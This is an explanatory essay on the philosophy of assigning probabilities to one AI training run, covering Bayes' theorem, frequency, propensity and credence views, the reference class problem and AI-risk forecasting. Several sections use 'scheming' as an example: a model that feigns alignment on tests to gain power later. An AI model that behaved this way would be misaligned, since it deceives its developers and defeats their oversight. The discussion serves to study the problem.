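# Prior probabilities for the outcome of a single AI training run

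## What does it mean to give odds on a training run before it starts?

A prior probability for a training run is a probability someone assigns, before the run begins, to a statement about the AI model it will produce, such as "the finished model will pass this exam" or "the finished model will deceive its testers." The companies that build the largest models usually train each one once, at great cost, and a bad result could harm many people outside the company. People therefore want such odds before there is a model to examine. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a legal framework, proposed by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before they start training it.

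### What happens in a training run

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment ("token") that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. A training run is the process that sets the weights.

The run begins with random weights, so the model's first predictions are noise. A program shuffles the training text and feeds it to the model in batches. For each batch, it compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and computes a single number for the error, called the loss. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which means using calculus to find which direction to nudge each weight to lower the loss. According to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), training one of the Pythia models, a family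 of small open language models, takes 143,000 such steps, each on 1,024 stretches of text about 2,000 tokens long. That comes to roughly 300 billion tokens.

All of this is pretraining, and it yields a model that continues text. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a task, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and gradient descent makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the model writes eight answers to each prompt. Algebra software checks the mathematics, test programs check the code, and a second language model scores conversation by comparing each answer with a reference. Every one of these rewards depends only on the answer, not on what led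 the model to give it.

Frontier developers follow the same broad order. In its technical report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes pretraining on internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by post-training meant to produce an assistant with particular values.

### The recipe and the seed

The recipe is everything the developers fix before a run: the model's architecture, the data, the reward, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of those changes. Finding a good recipe takes experiments. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports a search over learning rates and batch sizes for a fairly small model. In the stage that teaches the model to handle longer texts, the best learning rate led to a score of 57.0 on a long-text test, compared with 51.9 for the rate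 used at the end of pretraining. The whole search took about 1.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, more than ten times the roughly 1.47 × 10²¹ needed for a single run of the chosen recipe.

A recipe still leaves some things to a random number generator, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of random choices. Van der Wal and colleagues came close to repeating training runs exactly by keeping the data, code and settings of the Pythia models and changing only the seed. They added nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, for fifty runs in all. Their largest models have 410 million weights, a limit they attribute to the cost of computing. How much the results differ between runs that differ only in seed has to be measured. In this section, a training run means one complete execution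 of a recipe with one seed.

### Why a frontier run is unique

No developer runs the same frontier recipe fifty times, because one full run uses up a large part of its budget. A developer who could afford a second run would more likely spend the money on a better recipe than on repeating the first with a new random seed.

The training recipe is also new. Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, and Mathur reports that the company is reworking its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model earns reward). It is also vetting new algorithms before using them in training. Earlier Claude models are related to the next one but were trained differently. The odds may well shift with such changes, so any odds on a run are conditional on its recipe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,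 rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

The last kind of uniqueness is that a finished model changes the world in which any second run would take place, whereas a coin toss leaves the coin and the table much the same. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company now intends to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future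 ones. Text written by models also ends up in later training data.

### Two outcomes to bet on

Suppose that a developer has settled on a recipe and will start the run next week. She wants odds on two outcomes.

One possible outcome to bet on is a benchmark score. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 questions with known answers, and the outcome occurs if the finished model gets at least 800 of them right. Even a bet this simple has to specify which version of the model will be tested, because the score could depend on it. Anthropic, for instance, saves "snapshots" of a model at several points during training and also keeps versions without safeguards. Suppose this bet is on the final snapshot of the version meant for release. When the run ends, somebody tests that snapshot, counts the right answers and settles the bet.

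The other is scheming, which means performing well in training as a means of gaining power later. The term in this sense is central to *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a long report on whether pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce such models. A model is not a schemer if it pursues reward for its own sake, even if it understands how its training works and tailors its answers to the scoring, or if it does well because it has come to value what its developers hoped it would value. The definition depends on motive because all three kinds of model might give the same answers and collect the same reward.

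Nobody can directly observe, when a training run ends, whether it has produced a schemer, because a schemer, as Carlsmith points out, would pretend to be aligned on the tests designed to reveal its motives. He thinks the difficulty is worst where researchers can study only the model's behaviour and have no tools for understanding the computation inside it. A developer who bet on the outcome could have all the finished weights and still not know whether she had won.

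### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A horse at 7 to 5 to win has a probability of 7/12, to borrow an example from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and its handiest version uses odds. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

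posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis H before taking the evidence E into account. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of E if H is true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood divided by the probability of E if H is false. The posterior is the probability of H once E is known.

In the benchmark example, with invented numbers, the developer gives the outcome a probability of 1/4 before the run, which is odds of 1 to 3. Halfway through, she tests a snapshot, and it answers 600 questions correctly. She judges that a run that will reach 800 would have such a score at this point with probability 0.6, and a run that will fall short would have it with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The posterior odds are 1/3 × 3 = 1, or 1 to 1, so the probability has risen from 1/4 to 1/2.

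A colleague who accepts both likelihoods but started at odds of 1 to 12 ends at 1 to 4, a probability of 1/5. Both people updated on the same snapshot by the same factor, so their remaining disagreement comes entirely from their priors.

For scheming, the evidence may shift the odds much less. If a schemer and an honest model would each pass some behavioural test with probability 0.99, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. To the extent that the available evidence is like this, the odds given before the run will still hold after it.

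In textbook cases, a prior comes from counts. The encyclopedia's main example is a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million died that year, so the prior probability that this person died is 0.9%. Of the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, about 1.36 million died, so learning that the person is in that group raises the probability to 8.2%. These figures come from records of deaths and population, but the developer has no comparable records for her recipe because it has never been run.

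### Three readings of "probability"

The meaning of her 1/4 depends on what a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) covers half a dozen accounts, and three of them matter most for a training run.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in a reference class (a set of similar cases) in which the outcome occurs. On the chance reading, it is a property of the physical set-up, regardless of what anyone believes. On the credence reading, it is a person's degree of belief, which can be gauged by the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If that price is 25 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the model reaches 800, her credence is about 25%. Philosophers disagree about whether the frequency and chance readings apply to an event that happens only once.

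### The seed fraction

One quantity in the example does look like a frequency, although nobody has observed it. If the developer ran the same recipe with every possible seed, some share of the runs would end with a score of 800 or more. That share is the seed fraction, written θ. Scheming has its own θ under the same recipe, and the two may be very different. A 32-bit seed has 4,294,967,296 possible values, and the developer will try only one, so she can't find θ by counting.

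Suppose she knew that θ was 0.3 and had no information linking her particular seed to the result. A credence of 0.3 would then seem natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule that a rational agent's probability for an outcome, given that its relative frequency is x, is x. But someone who has already run seed 42 and seen the score should go by the score.

In fact she is unsure what θ is, and so she has to spread her credence over its possible values. A basic rule of probability covers this case. To find the probability of an outcome, take its probability under each possibility, weight it by the probability of that possibility, and add up. Under the possibility that θ = x, the probability of the outcome is just x. Hence

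P(outcome) = Σ P(θ = x) · x

where the sum runs over all the values that θ might take. The right-hand side is the average of θ, weighted by her uncertainty about it. If she gives probability 0.7 to θ = 0.1 and 0.3 to θ = 0.6, her probability for the outcome is 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25, which is the 1 to 3 she started with.

Very different opinions can have the same average. The three people in the table all give even odds on the run. The last column shows what each should expect of a second run, with the same recipe and a new random seed, after learning that the outcome occurred in the first.

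| Opinion about θ | Probability for the first run | Probability for a second run, after the outcome occurred in the first |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 1 |

The person in the top row thinks the seed determines the outcome, so they learn nothing about other seeds from the first result. The person in the bottom row thinks the outcome depends entirely on the recipe and is certain about other seeds after a single run. The middle figure comes from Bayes' theorem. A success is nine times as probable if θ is 0.9 as if it is 0.1, so the weights shift from equal to 0.9 and 0.1, and the new average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

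If the developer runs her recipe only once, these three people would accept the same bets on the result. When the outcome is the benchmark score, a second run would show how they differ. When the outcome is scheming, even a second run might not show this, because the last column applies only if somebody can tell how the first run came out.

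## Can something that happens only once have a probability?

The developer's odds of 1 to 3 concern the single run she will start next week. Some theorists hold that only a share of many runs, like the seed fraction, is a probability, and that odds on her run alone are meaningless. Others think a single run can have a probability, but they disagree about what kind.

### Frequencies in a long series

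The Victorian logician John Venn held that probability deals with long series. Suppose that eight in ten men aged fifty live another eleven years. We can't tell from this series whether John Smith, aged fifty, will be one of them. Venn accepted that we could ask instead what proportion of men in Smith's circumstances survive, and act on the answer because we have nothing better, but that proportion still describes the group rather than Smith himself.

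The applied mathematician Richard von Mises gave the frequency view a mathematical form in his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*. He defined a collective (*kollektiv*) as an infinite sequence of results that meets two conditions. First, the share of each result must approach a limit as the sequence goes on. Second, that limit must be the same in any part of the sequence that a gambler could pick out using only the position of each term and the results before it. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... fails the second condition because half its terms are ones, but picking every second term gives only ones. The probability of a result within a collective is the limit of its share. Von Mises answered the objection that real sequences are finite by pointing out that real lines are finite too, yet geometry assumes infinite ones.

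Von Mises declined to discuss the probability that Napoleon was a solar myth, because the question does not belong to any series of uniform observations. He also denied that a single event within such a series has a probability of its own. Yap, in an article on teaching probability, retells his example of "Mr. X", a man of forty, whose probability of death is a property of the population of insured men and not of any one man in it. In a review, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) concluded that on von Mises's definition it makes no sense to ask for the chance of a six on a particular throw.

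For a training run, the natural collective is an endless series of runs of the same recipe, each with a freshly drawn seed. The share of runs that reach 800 would settle at θ, and it would also settle at θ among only the runs that came straight after a success. θ might therefore count as a probability in von Mises's sense, but this is doubtful. He wanted a theory of mass phenomena that people can observe, and nobody will observe this series. In the summary at the end of *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, he also denied that a statistical theory of large things is compatible with a deterministic theory of small ones. Either way, the developer's 1/4 is not a probability in his sense, because it applies only to next week's run.

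### A tendency in the set-up

Karl Popper began as a frequency theorist and changed his mind in the 1950s, partly because of a puzzle about dice. Suppose a loaded die shows a six a quarter of the time, and somebody throws it a great many times but includes two or three throws of a fair die. The frequency of sixes in the whole sequence is 1/4. Yet the probability of a six on one of the fair throws is surely 1/6, although that throw belongs to the sequence as much as any other. A frequentist can reply that the fair throws belong to a different, imaginary sequence of fair throws only. But then the physical conditions of the throw decide which sequence counts, and Popper concluded that the probability belongs to those conditions. In his view, they have a propensity, a tendency of a certain strength, to produce the result, and this propensity produces the steady frequencies. The idea also suited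 quantum physics, which assigns a probability to the decay of a single atom at a particular moment.

Later propensity theorists disagree about whether the tendency belongs to a kind of set-up or to each trial. Donald Gillies ties propensities to repeatable conditions, so on his view the recipe would have a propensity, which would show up in the long run as θ. Ronald Giere assigns propensities to single trials. He does not define propensity in simpler terms, and he points out that physicists do not define electric charge that way either. If he is right, next week's run can have a propensity to reach 800 even if nobody ever repeats it.

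Assigning a propensity to a training run's outcome requires specifying the conditions of the run. If those conditions include the random seed as well as the training recipe, they may determine the result completely, and then the propensity can only be 0 or 1.

Paul Humphreys raised another difficulty in 1985. Causes have tendencies to produce effects, but Bayes' theorem also involves probabilities that go from effects back to causes. A recipe may have a tendency to produce a schemer, and a schemer may have a tendency to pass a certain test, but it is hard to see how a passed test could have a tendency to have come from a schemer. After testing, the developer will want to know the probability of scheming given a pass, so even someone who believes in propensities seems to need another kind of probability.

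### A price for a bet

In *Truth and probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) treated probability as a person's degree of belief. He understood a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which shows in the person's choices. He worked from preferences rather than money bets, which measure belief only roughly because some people dislike gambling and a dollar matters more to some than to others.

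He begins with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin will land heads. Suppose she would rather have a holiday than a bicycle, but doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the bicycle on tails or the other way round. Then she believes "heads" to degree 1/2. The coin can now be used to put her prizes on a scale. If she is indifferent between one prize for certain and a coin toss between a better and a worse one, the certain prize lies halfway between them in value. This scale can then measure her belief in anything else. Say she is indifferent between something worth 25 to her for certain and a gamble that leaves her with 100 if the model reaches 800 and with 0 if it falls short. These values already include how much she cares about the model itself. Her degree of belief that the model will reach 800 is then (25 − 0) / (100 −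 0) = 1/4, and measuring it doesn't involve a second run.

Ramsey argued that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability because anyone whose beliefs break them is open to a "book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a colleague would pay 25 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the model reaches 800, and 85 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If somebody sells him both, he pays $1.10 and gets back exactly one dollar, so he loses ten cents whether or not the model reaches 800.

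The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar view independently and put it more bluntly, writing that probability does not exist. He meant that it exists only in people's minds. He treated a single, well-described event as the normal case for probability, and past frequencies as evidence that might change someone's opinion about that event. He required the event to be definite enough for a bet on it to have a clear winner. Scheming meets that requirement poorly, unlike the benchmark score. Ramsey's version works better for scheming. He imagined an experimenter with the powers of the Almighty who offers a person choices between ways the world might go, and she can prefer one world to another without ever finding out which she is in.

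Coherence constrains probabilities very little. A developer who assigns a probability of 0.001 to scheming and 0.999 to its absence is coherent, and so is one who swaps the two numbers. Ramsey distinguished this logic of consistency from a larger logic of truth, which would be needed to determine which coherent opinions are reasonable.

The value of a single-case probability may depend on its use. In a review of von Mises's book for the Mathematical Association of America, the reviewer cites the statistician John Tukey's 1960 distinction between conclusions, which scientists reach as evidence accumulates, and decisions, which someone has to make once and for all. The reviewer thinks that Bayesian methods appeal for decisions and that von Mises cared about conclusions. A physicist can leave the single case alone, but a developer has to either start the training run or call it off.

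### From chance to credence

A person can believe both in chances out in the world and in degrees of belief. The philosopher David Lewis did, and in 1980 he proposed a rule to connect them, the Principal Principle. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, that is, the degrees of belief of a reasonable person before any evidence comes in. Let A be an outcome, X the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E any further evidence that is admissible at that time. Then

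C(A | X and E) = x

If the developer is sure that her run has a 0.3 chance of reaching 800, her credence that it will should also be 0.3, and it should stay there when she hears that a colleague expects a failure or that an earlier model did badly. Such news could matter only as evidence about the chance, which she already knows. Evidence is inadmissible if it bears on the outcome in any way other than through its chance. For example, a reliable report from the future that gave the model's final score would be inadmissible, and she should not stick to 0.3 after reading it.

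When she doesn't know the chance, the rule leads to the same weighted average as for θ, with the chance in place of the seed fraction. De Finetti didn't believe in chances, so he didn't need the rule. For people who do believe in them, the rule doesn't determine the value of x, and they usually estimate a chance from frequencies in similar cases.

### Which cases are similar?

Every event belongs to many classes at once, and the probability we assign it can depend on which class we use. Venn gave the example of a man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer. He supposed that 98 in 100 men of that age survive another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 cancer patients. Hans Reichenbach later named this difficulty the problem of the reference class.

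The developer faces it too. Suppose that testers have tried her benchmark on 400 language models, with these invented results:

| Reference class | Models tested | Reached 800 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All language models | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Models by this developer | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Models trained with heavy reinforcement learning | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| This developer's models with heavy reinforcement learning | 3 | 2 | 67% |
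| Models trained with next week's recipe | 0 | – | – |

Each share is correct, and the run belongs to every one of these classes. One could choose the narrowest class, but here narrowing reduces the number of models from 400 to three and then to none. Venn advised narrowing only while the closer resemblance is worth having fewer cases, and he called the reason for stopping practical rather than theoretical.

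She also can't work out the narrow figure from the broad ones. The 75% and the 25% would be the same whether none or all of the three models in the fourth row had reached 800. Venn also gave an example of this, in which nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. Those two figures don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should live there.

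With scheming, she would have no percentages to choose between. Nobody has a reliable list of which past models were schemers, so she could not fill in the column of successes for any row.

Von Mises accepted that one event could have different probabilities in different collectives, because he never claimed that the event had a probability of its own. Critics have often treated the problem as fatal to frequentism and a good reason to choose another account. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the other accounts have the same problem. A propensity depends on whether we describe the set-up as "the recipe" or "the recipe with this seed". Anyone who counts equally possible cases must first decide how to divide up the possibilities. If a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, it varies with the evidence used.

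Hájek argues that subjectivists, who treat probabilities as betting rates, face a dilemma. Those who demand only coherence escape the problem, because the developer can simply announce a rate, but they can't explain why anyone should let it guide their actions. Those who also want credences to respect known frequencies have to say which frequencies, so the developer has to choose again among 10%, 75% and 25%. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic. There would then be one probability of reaching 800 given that the model is this developer's and another given heavy reinforcement learning, with no single unconditional probability underlying them. He admits that she would still have to choose which one to act on.

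A Bayesian will say that she should condition on everything she knows, which does pick out one credence. But no past run shares everything she knows about this one, so the number has to come from her judgement of which features matter and how much. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors read probabilities as credences about individual patients. Devanesan replies that the hard part is deciding what such a judgement should take into account, and that Fuller's proposal doesn't help with this.

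Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that someone who makes many predictions at once can use purely statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem across the whole set. They do not think these tools can solve it for a single case, such as the developer's one training run.

### Odds on an AI catastrophe

The best-known dispute over single-case probabilities in AI is about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability estimate, and that all three fail for existential risk.

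An inductive estimate rests on past cases. Insurers do this well for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice of past data might change the result by 20%. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the central uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They grant that no event has a clearly correct reference class, but they consider this problem a matter of degree and AI an extreme case.

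A deductive estimate rests on a theory of how the event comes about. The paper's example of a successful one is the estimate of asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives a rough size at which the dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. With AI, the unknowns include technical progress and how governments behave, and according to the paper there is no comparable theory of either.

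That leaves subjective estimation, which they regard as guesswork. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the high estimates among AI experts were still at least a hundred times the low ones among experienced forecasters after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. They add that a forecaster's good track record on other events doesn't help much, because extinction is too unlike those events.

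Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on forecasts that nobody can justify to the people affected. They don't object to these forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them. They also largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, which puts them much closer to Ramsey than to von Mises on this question.

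Some replies overlook this. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. That charge would be serious if they thought one-off events had no probability, but it has less force because they accept such probabilities and object that these particular ones are badly supported.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues more practically that words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers, while numbers let readers see how far apart two people are and what would change their estimates. She was a product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, and wrote in a personal capacity. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US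 power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% probability, raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it 80%, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. Someone who gives an event a probability of 1% can raise any other probability by at most a factor of 100 on learning that the event has happened, and here that limit is one in ten thousand. The mistake hardly damages Hickman's argument and in a way helps it, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had gone from "negligible" to "very unlikely" instead of using numbers.

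She also cites Metaculus's forecast of the war in Ukraine as a success. In mid-December 2021, its forecasters put the probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, while some news outlets were still publishing confident denials, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that a crowd can forecast an event with no obvious reference class, but weaker evidence that it can forecast extinction, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where questions come up often enough for forecasters to build a track record.

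Hickman's argument is stronger when she turns to the essay's own predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower it. Their principle that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom is about government and doesn't support their prediction.

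None of these replies provides the missing evidence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that it is hard to get because a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far, which would probably give a tiny probability of extinction, would describe today's systems and not the future ones that people worry about.

The developer's two bets each concern a single run, so the dispute about what a probability means applies almost equally to both, although de Finetti's requirement that a bet have a clear winner counts against the scheming bet. The bets differ much more in how reliable their probabilities can be. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting scores on capability benchmarks is worthwhile because such questions recur and a forecaster can show skill at them. For scheming, the developer has no counts of past cases to start from and no record of settled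 bets. She could state a credence of 5% to tell her colleagues what she believes, but to persuade a sceptic she would need a theory of how a training recipe gives rise to motives.

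## If a run is a fixed computation, where does the uncertainty come from?

A training run is a computer program, and a program that starts from the same inputs and does the same arithmetic produces the same output. Once the developer has chosen her code, data and seed, they determine the final weights and therefore the benchmark score. Anyone who thinks chance is a property of the physical set-up then seems forced to say that her run's chance of reaching 800 is either 0 or 1, and that it already had that value last week.

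Under Lewis's rule, she should match her credence to the chance, averaging over the possible values if she is unsure. When the only possible values are 0 and 1, that average is P(chance = 1), which is just her credence that the run will succeed. That credence is what she was trying to justify, so the rule doesn't help her.

### How repeatable a run is

In practice, repeating a run with the same seed often gives slightly different weights. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four significant digits rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

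Most developers train large models on GPUs, chips that split a long sum among thousands of parallel units and then add up the partial results. On many systems, the order of addition depends on which unit finishes first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese language models, identifies this as the typical reason training is not repeatable.

The discrepancy starts in the last digits and can grow. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration end with meaningfully different models even when they differ only by effects this small. In a test of low-precision training in *CertiSum* (2026), the training loss changed when the model was spread over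 four GPUs instead of two.

Engineers can remove this noise if they accept slower training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible one gives the same result, bit for bit, on different kinds of machine. Reproducibility is harder, partly because a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different series of random numbers from the same seed. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and replaced the random number generators, then trained a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can now repeat any single step of that run on ordinary hardware and check that every bit matches. Training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software. DeepSeek's engineers, who wanted determinism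 mainly for finding bugs, report only a minimal slowdown on a far larger system.

Rounding noise is therefore a poor basis for chance. On ordinary software, nobody controls the seed or the order of the additions, so θ has to be a share of all combinations of the two. On deterministic software, the run is a fixed computation again. It would be odd if the developer's credence of 1/4 made sense on the first system and became meaningless when she installed the second.

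### Doubt about the starting point

The same puzzle arises in roulette. The wheel's initial speed determines where it stops, yet people give red and black equal odds on a wheel with equal numbers of each. Henri Poincaré in 1896 and Eberhard Hopf in the 1930s developed an explanation that philosophers call the method of arbitrary functions. *A Humean Guide to Spielraum Probabilities* traces similar ideas back to Johannes von Kries.

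The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a modern version in *Probability Out Of Determinism*. He imagines a wheel with equal red and black sections and a fixed pointer. A slightly faster spin carries the wheel slightly further, so the result alternates between red and black as the initial speed rises. On a line showing all possible speeds, the results form thin stripes. Suppose for simplicity that every stripe has the same width δ.

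Nobody knows the speed of the next spin, so let f be its probability density, a curve whose area over any range of speeds is the probability that the speed falls in that range. Let V be the total variation of f, the sum of all its rises and falls. A curve with a single peak of height h rises by h and falls by h, so its V is 2h.

Now pair each red stripe with the black stripe just above it. Every point in a red stripe has a partner in the black one that is exactly δ faster. If rₖ is the speed at which the k-th red stripe begins, then

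P(red) − P(black) = ∫₀^δ Σₖ [f(rₖ + t) − f(rₖ + t + δ)] dt

For any fixed t, the sum adds up changes in f over stretches of the line that do not overlap, so its size can't exceed V. The integral covers a length δ, so the whole difference is at most δV. Since P(red) and P(black) add up to 1, P(red) differs from ½ by half of that difference:

|P(red) − ½| ≤ δV/2

Suppose the stripes are 0.01 turns per second wide. One observer thinks the speed is between 2 and 4 turns per second, with a triangular density that peaks at height 1. Her V is 2, so her probability for red is within 0.01 of ½. Another is sure the speed is between 4 and 5, with a peak of height 2, so his V is 4 and his probability is within 0.02 of ½. They can't both be right about the speed, but they will accept almost the same bets on the colour. The function f is called "arbitrary" because its details hardly affect the probability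 of red. Halving the width of the stripes would halve both bounds.

The density can't be completely arbitrary, though, because the argument needs it to be nearly flat across neighbouring stripes. If a third observer had measured the speed to within a single stripe, the density would have to reach at least 100 there, V would be at least 200, and the bound would be 1 or more, which rules out nothing. Hopf pointed out that the stripes get finer at higher speeds, so in the limit almost any density will do. Strevens objects that no croupier spins a wheel that fast, and that only the speeds people actually use can explain what happens.

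The same reasoning works for probabilities other than a half. If one third of the sections are red, about a third of every small range of speeds leads to red, so the probability of red is close to 1/3. Strevens calls the share within a small range the strike ratio, and calls the mechanism microconstant if that ratio is the same in every small range.

### A test with coins

A tossed coin works in much the same way. Tiny differences in the push and the spin decide the result, so a simple mechanical model gives heads a probability of ½. In 2007 the mathematicians Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery refined the model to include the slight wobble people give a coin when they flip it. A wobbling coin spends more of its flight with the side that started on top facing up. The three measured the wobble by attaching ribbons to some coins and filming others with a high-speed camera,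 and from this they predicted that a coin would land on the side it started on about 51% of the time.

It is hard to tell by counting whether a coin lands on the side it started on 51% of the time or 50%. Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that it takes about 250,000 tosses. In an earlier experiment, two people made 20,000 tosses each, one starting with heads up and the other with tails up. The first got 10,231 same-side landings and the second 10,014, which did not settle the question.

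Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) settled the question in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, for which 48 people filmed themselves making 350,757 tosses with 44 kinds of coin. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8% (95% interval 50.6% to 50.9%), and came up heads 175,421 times, or 50.0%. So the mechanics of a toss had given roughly the right probability, including a bias that a coin's symmetry doesn't suggest, before anyone had counted enough tosses to detect it.

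That is encouraging for somebody who wants odds on a training run, because it shows that knowing a mechanism can partly replace a record of repeated trials. But the prediction also depended on measurements of real people tossing coins, and it was only an average. Individual tossers ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, so it would help to know who was tossing before betting on a particular toss. The bias also shrank as people practised, and Bartoš and colleagues suggest this may be because practice makes a toss less wobbly.

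### Is this really chance?

Some philosophers refuse to call probabilities in a deterministic system "chances". Strevens reports that James Fetzer, Ronald Giere and Jonathan Schaffer regard them as a substitute for real chances. Strevens is content to let them reserve the word. Biologists and physicists assign probabilities to processes that are deterministic or very nearly so, and he wants to know what makes such a claim true or false.

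The stripes alone don't explain the probability, because the argument also assumed a smooth density over the initial speeds, and a density already assigns probabilities. Strevens replaces the density with facts about frequencies. On his account, red has a probability equal to its strike ratio if the wheel is microconstant and if, in nearly all long series of spins on similar wheels, the speeds people actually gave the wheel were smoothly spread. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, instead takes the density from the credences that a reasonable person could start with. Rosenthal identifies the probability with the share of possible initial states that lead to the outcome, as long as that share is about the same in every region that isn't too small.

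Gallow, Strevens and Rosenthal would all give about ½ for red. On Gallow's view, the number depends partly on the person making the bet, while Strevens and Rosenthal try to define the probability without mentioning anyone's beliefs. Strevens's version also needs a rule for deciding which wheels count as similar, so the reference class problem returns, though in a mild form, since people spin most wheels in much the same way.

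### From seeds to outcomes

For a training run, the seed corresponds to the initial speed. All the possible seeds can be listed in order, each marked red if the finished model would reach 800 and black if it wouldn't. The argument about the wheel applies if every block of, say, a million neighbouring seeds contains about the same share of red. That share would be θ, and anyone whose credence was spread fairly evenly over the seeds would give a probability close to θ that the model reaches 800.

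There is good reason to expect this pattern. A random number generator should turn neighbouring seeds into unrelated starting weights, so the successes should fall along the line as if at random. If θ is 0.3, the share in a block of a million seeds would then typically differ from 0.3 by only about 0.0005. This supports the step from "30% of seeds succeed" to "my credence in this run should be 0.3", which seemed natural but had no argument for it.

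It is less clear how success and failure are arranged among the starting weights than among the seeds. Two models that begin with almost the same weights might end up on opposite sides of 800, so that success and failure are finely mixed, like the stripes on the wheel. Or success might fill large regions of the space of starting weights. The recipe would still have a definite θ in that case, but θ could shift if the developer drew her starting weights from a slightly wider or narrower range. The large effects of one-bit changes suggest that the finished weights are finely mixed, but two models with very different weights can have the same score. Experiments are needed to find out how often a change of seed changes the score.

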